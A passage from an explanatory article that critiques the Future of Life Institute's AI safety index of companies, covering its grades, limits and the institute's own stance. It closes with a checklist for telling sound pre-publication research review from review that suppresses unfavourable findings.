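| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

None of the 37 indicators covers pre-publication review of research. Companies get high grades for information sharing mostly by doing things like publishing the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, joining voluntary reporting schemes and supporting regulation, so a company could get a B+ and still suppress unfavourable studies.

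The experts' comments on independence are more relevant. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executive approval. They credited Anthropic with outside reviews of its risk reports but said it lacked an independent audit. They found Meta's whistleblower rules reasonable but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. These comments mostly concern decisions about deploying models and handling staff complaints, but a company whose safety staff can't overrule executives on a product launch is unlikely to let them do so on a paper.

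The index has serious limits, many of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. It can't verify companies' claims, and it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. Its evidence predates the Hugging Face attack and the agreements for embedded evaluators. The individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F. The index also gives OpenAI a C overall in its table but a C+ in its text. The C fits the cut-offs used for the other companies.

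The Future of Life Institute is also not neutral. In early 2026, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The indicators in its index include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so a sceptic can check much of their reasoning. The index is useful for finding documents and noticing large differences, such as the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much.

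### A short checklist

Any one bad sign may have an innocent explanation. Several together would justify asking for the internal records.

| Signs of a sound process | Signs of a bad one |
|---|---|
| The same rules and deadlines apply to findings about the company and about its competitors | Findings that embarrass the company take much longer to clear than others of similar hazard |
| Reviewers record hazard, trade secrets, legal risk and reputation as separate reasons | Reviewers call everything they withhold "sensitive" |
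| The public log lists every restriction and when it will end | Outsiders learn about restrictions only from former employees |
| Reviewers remove dangerous methods and leave unwelcome conclusions alone | Reviewers ask authors for a more positive tone |
| Someone with no stake in sales can overrule management, and has done so | Every appeal ends with an executive who is responsible for the product |
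| The company registers studies and accounts for those it doesn't publish | Nobody outside knows how many studies the company started |
| Claims of danger include a baseline and an outside check | Claims of danger come with a product launch and no way to test them |
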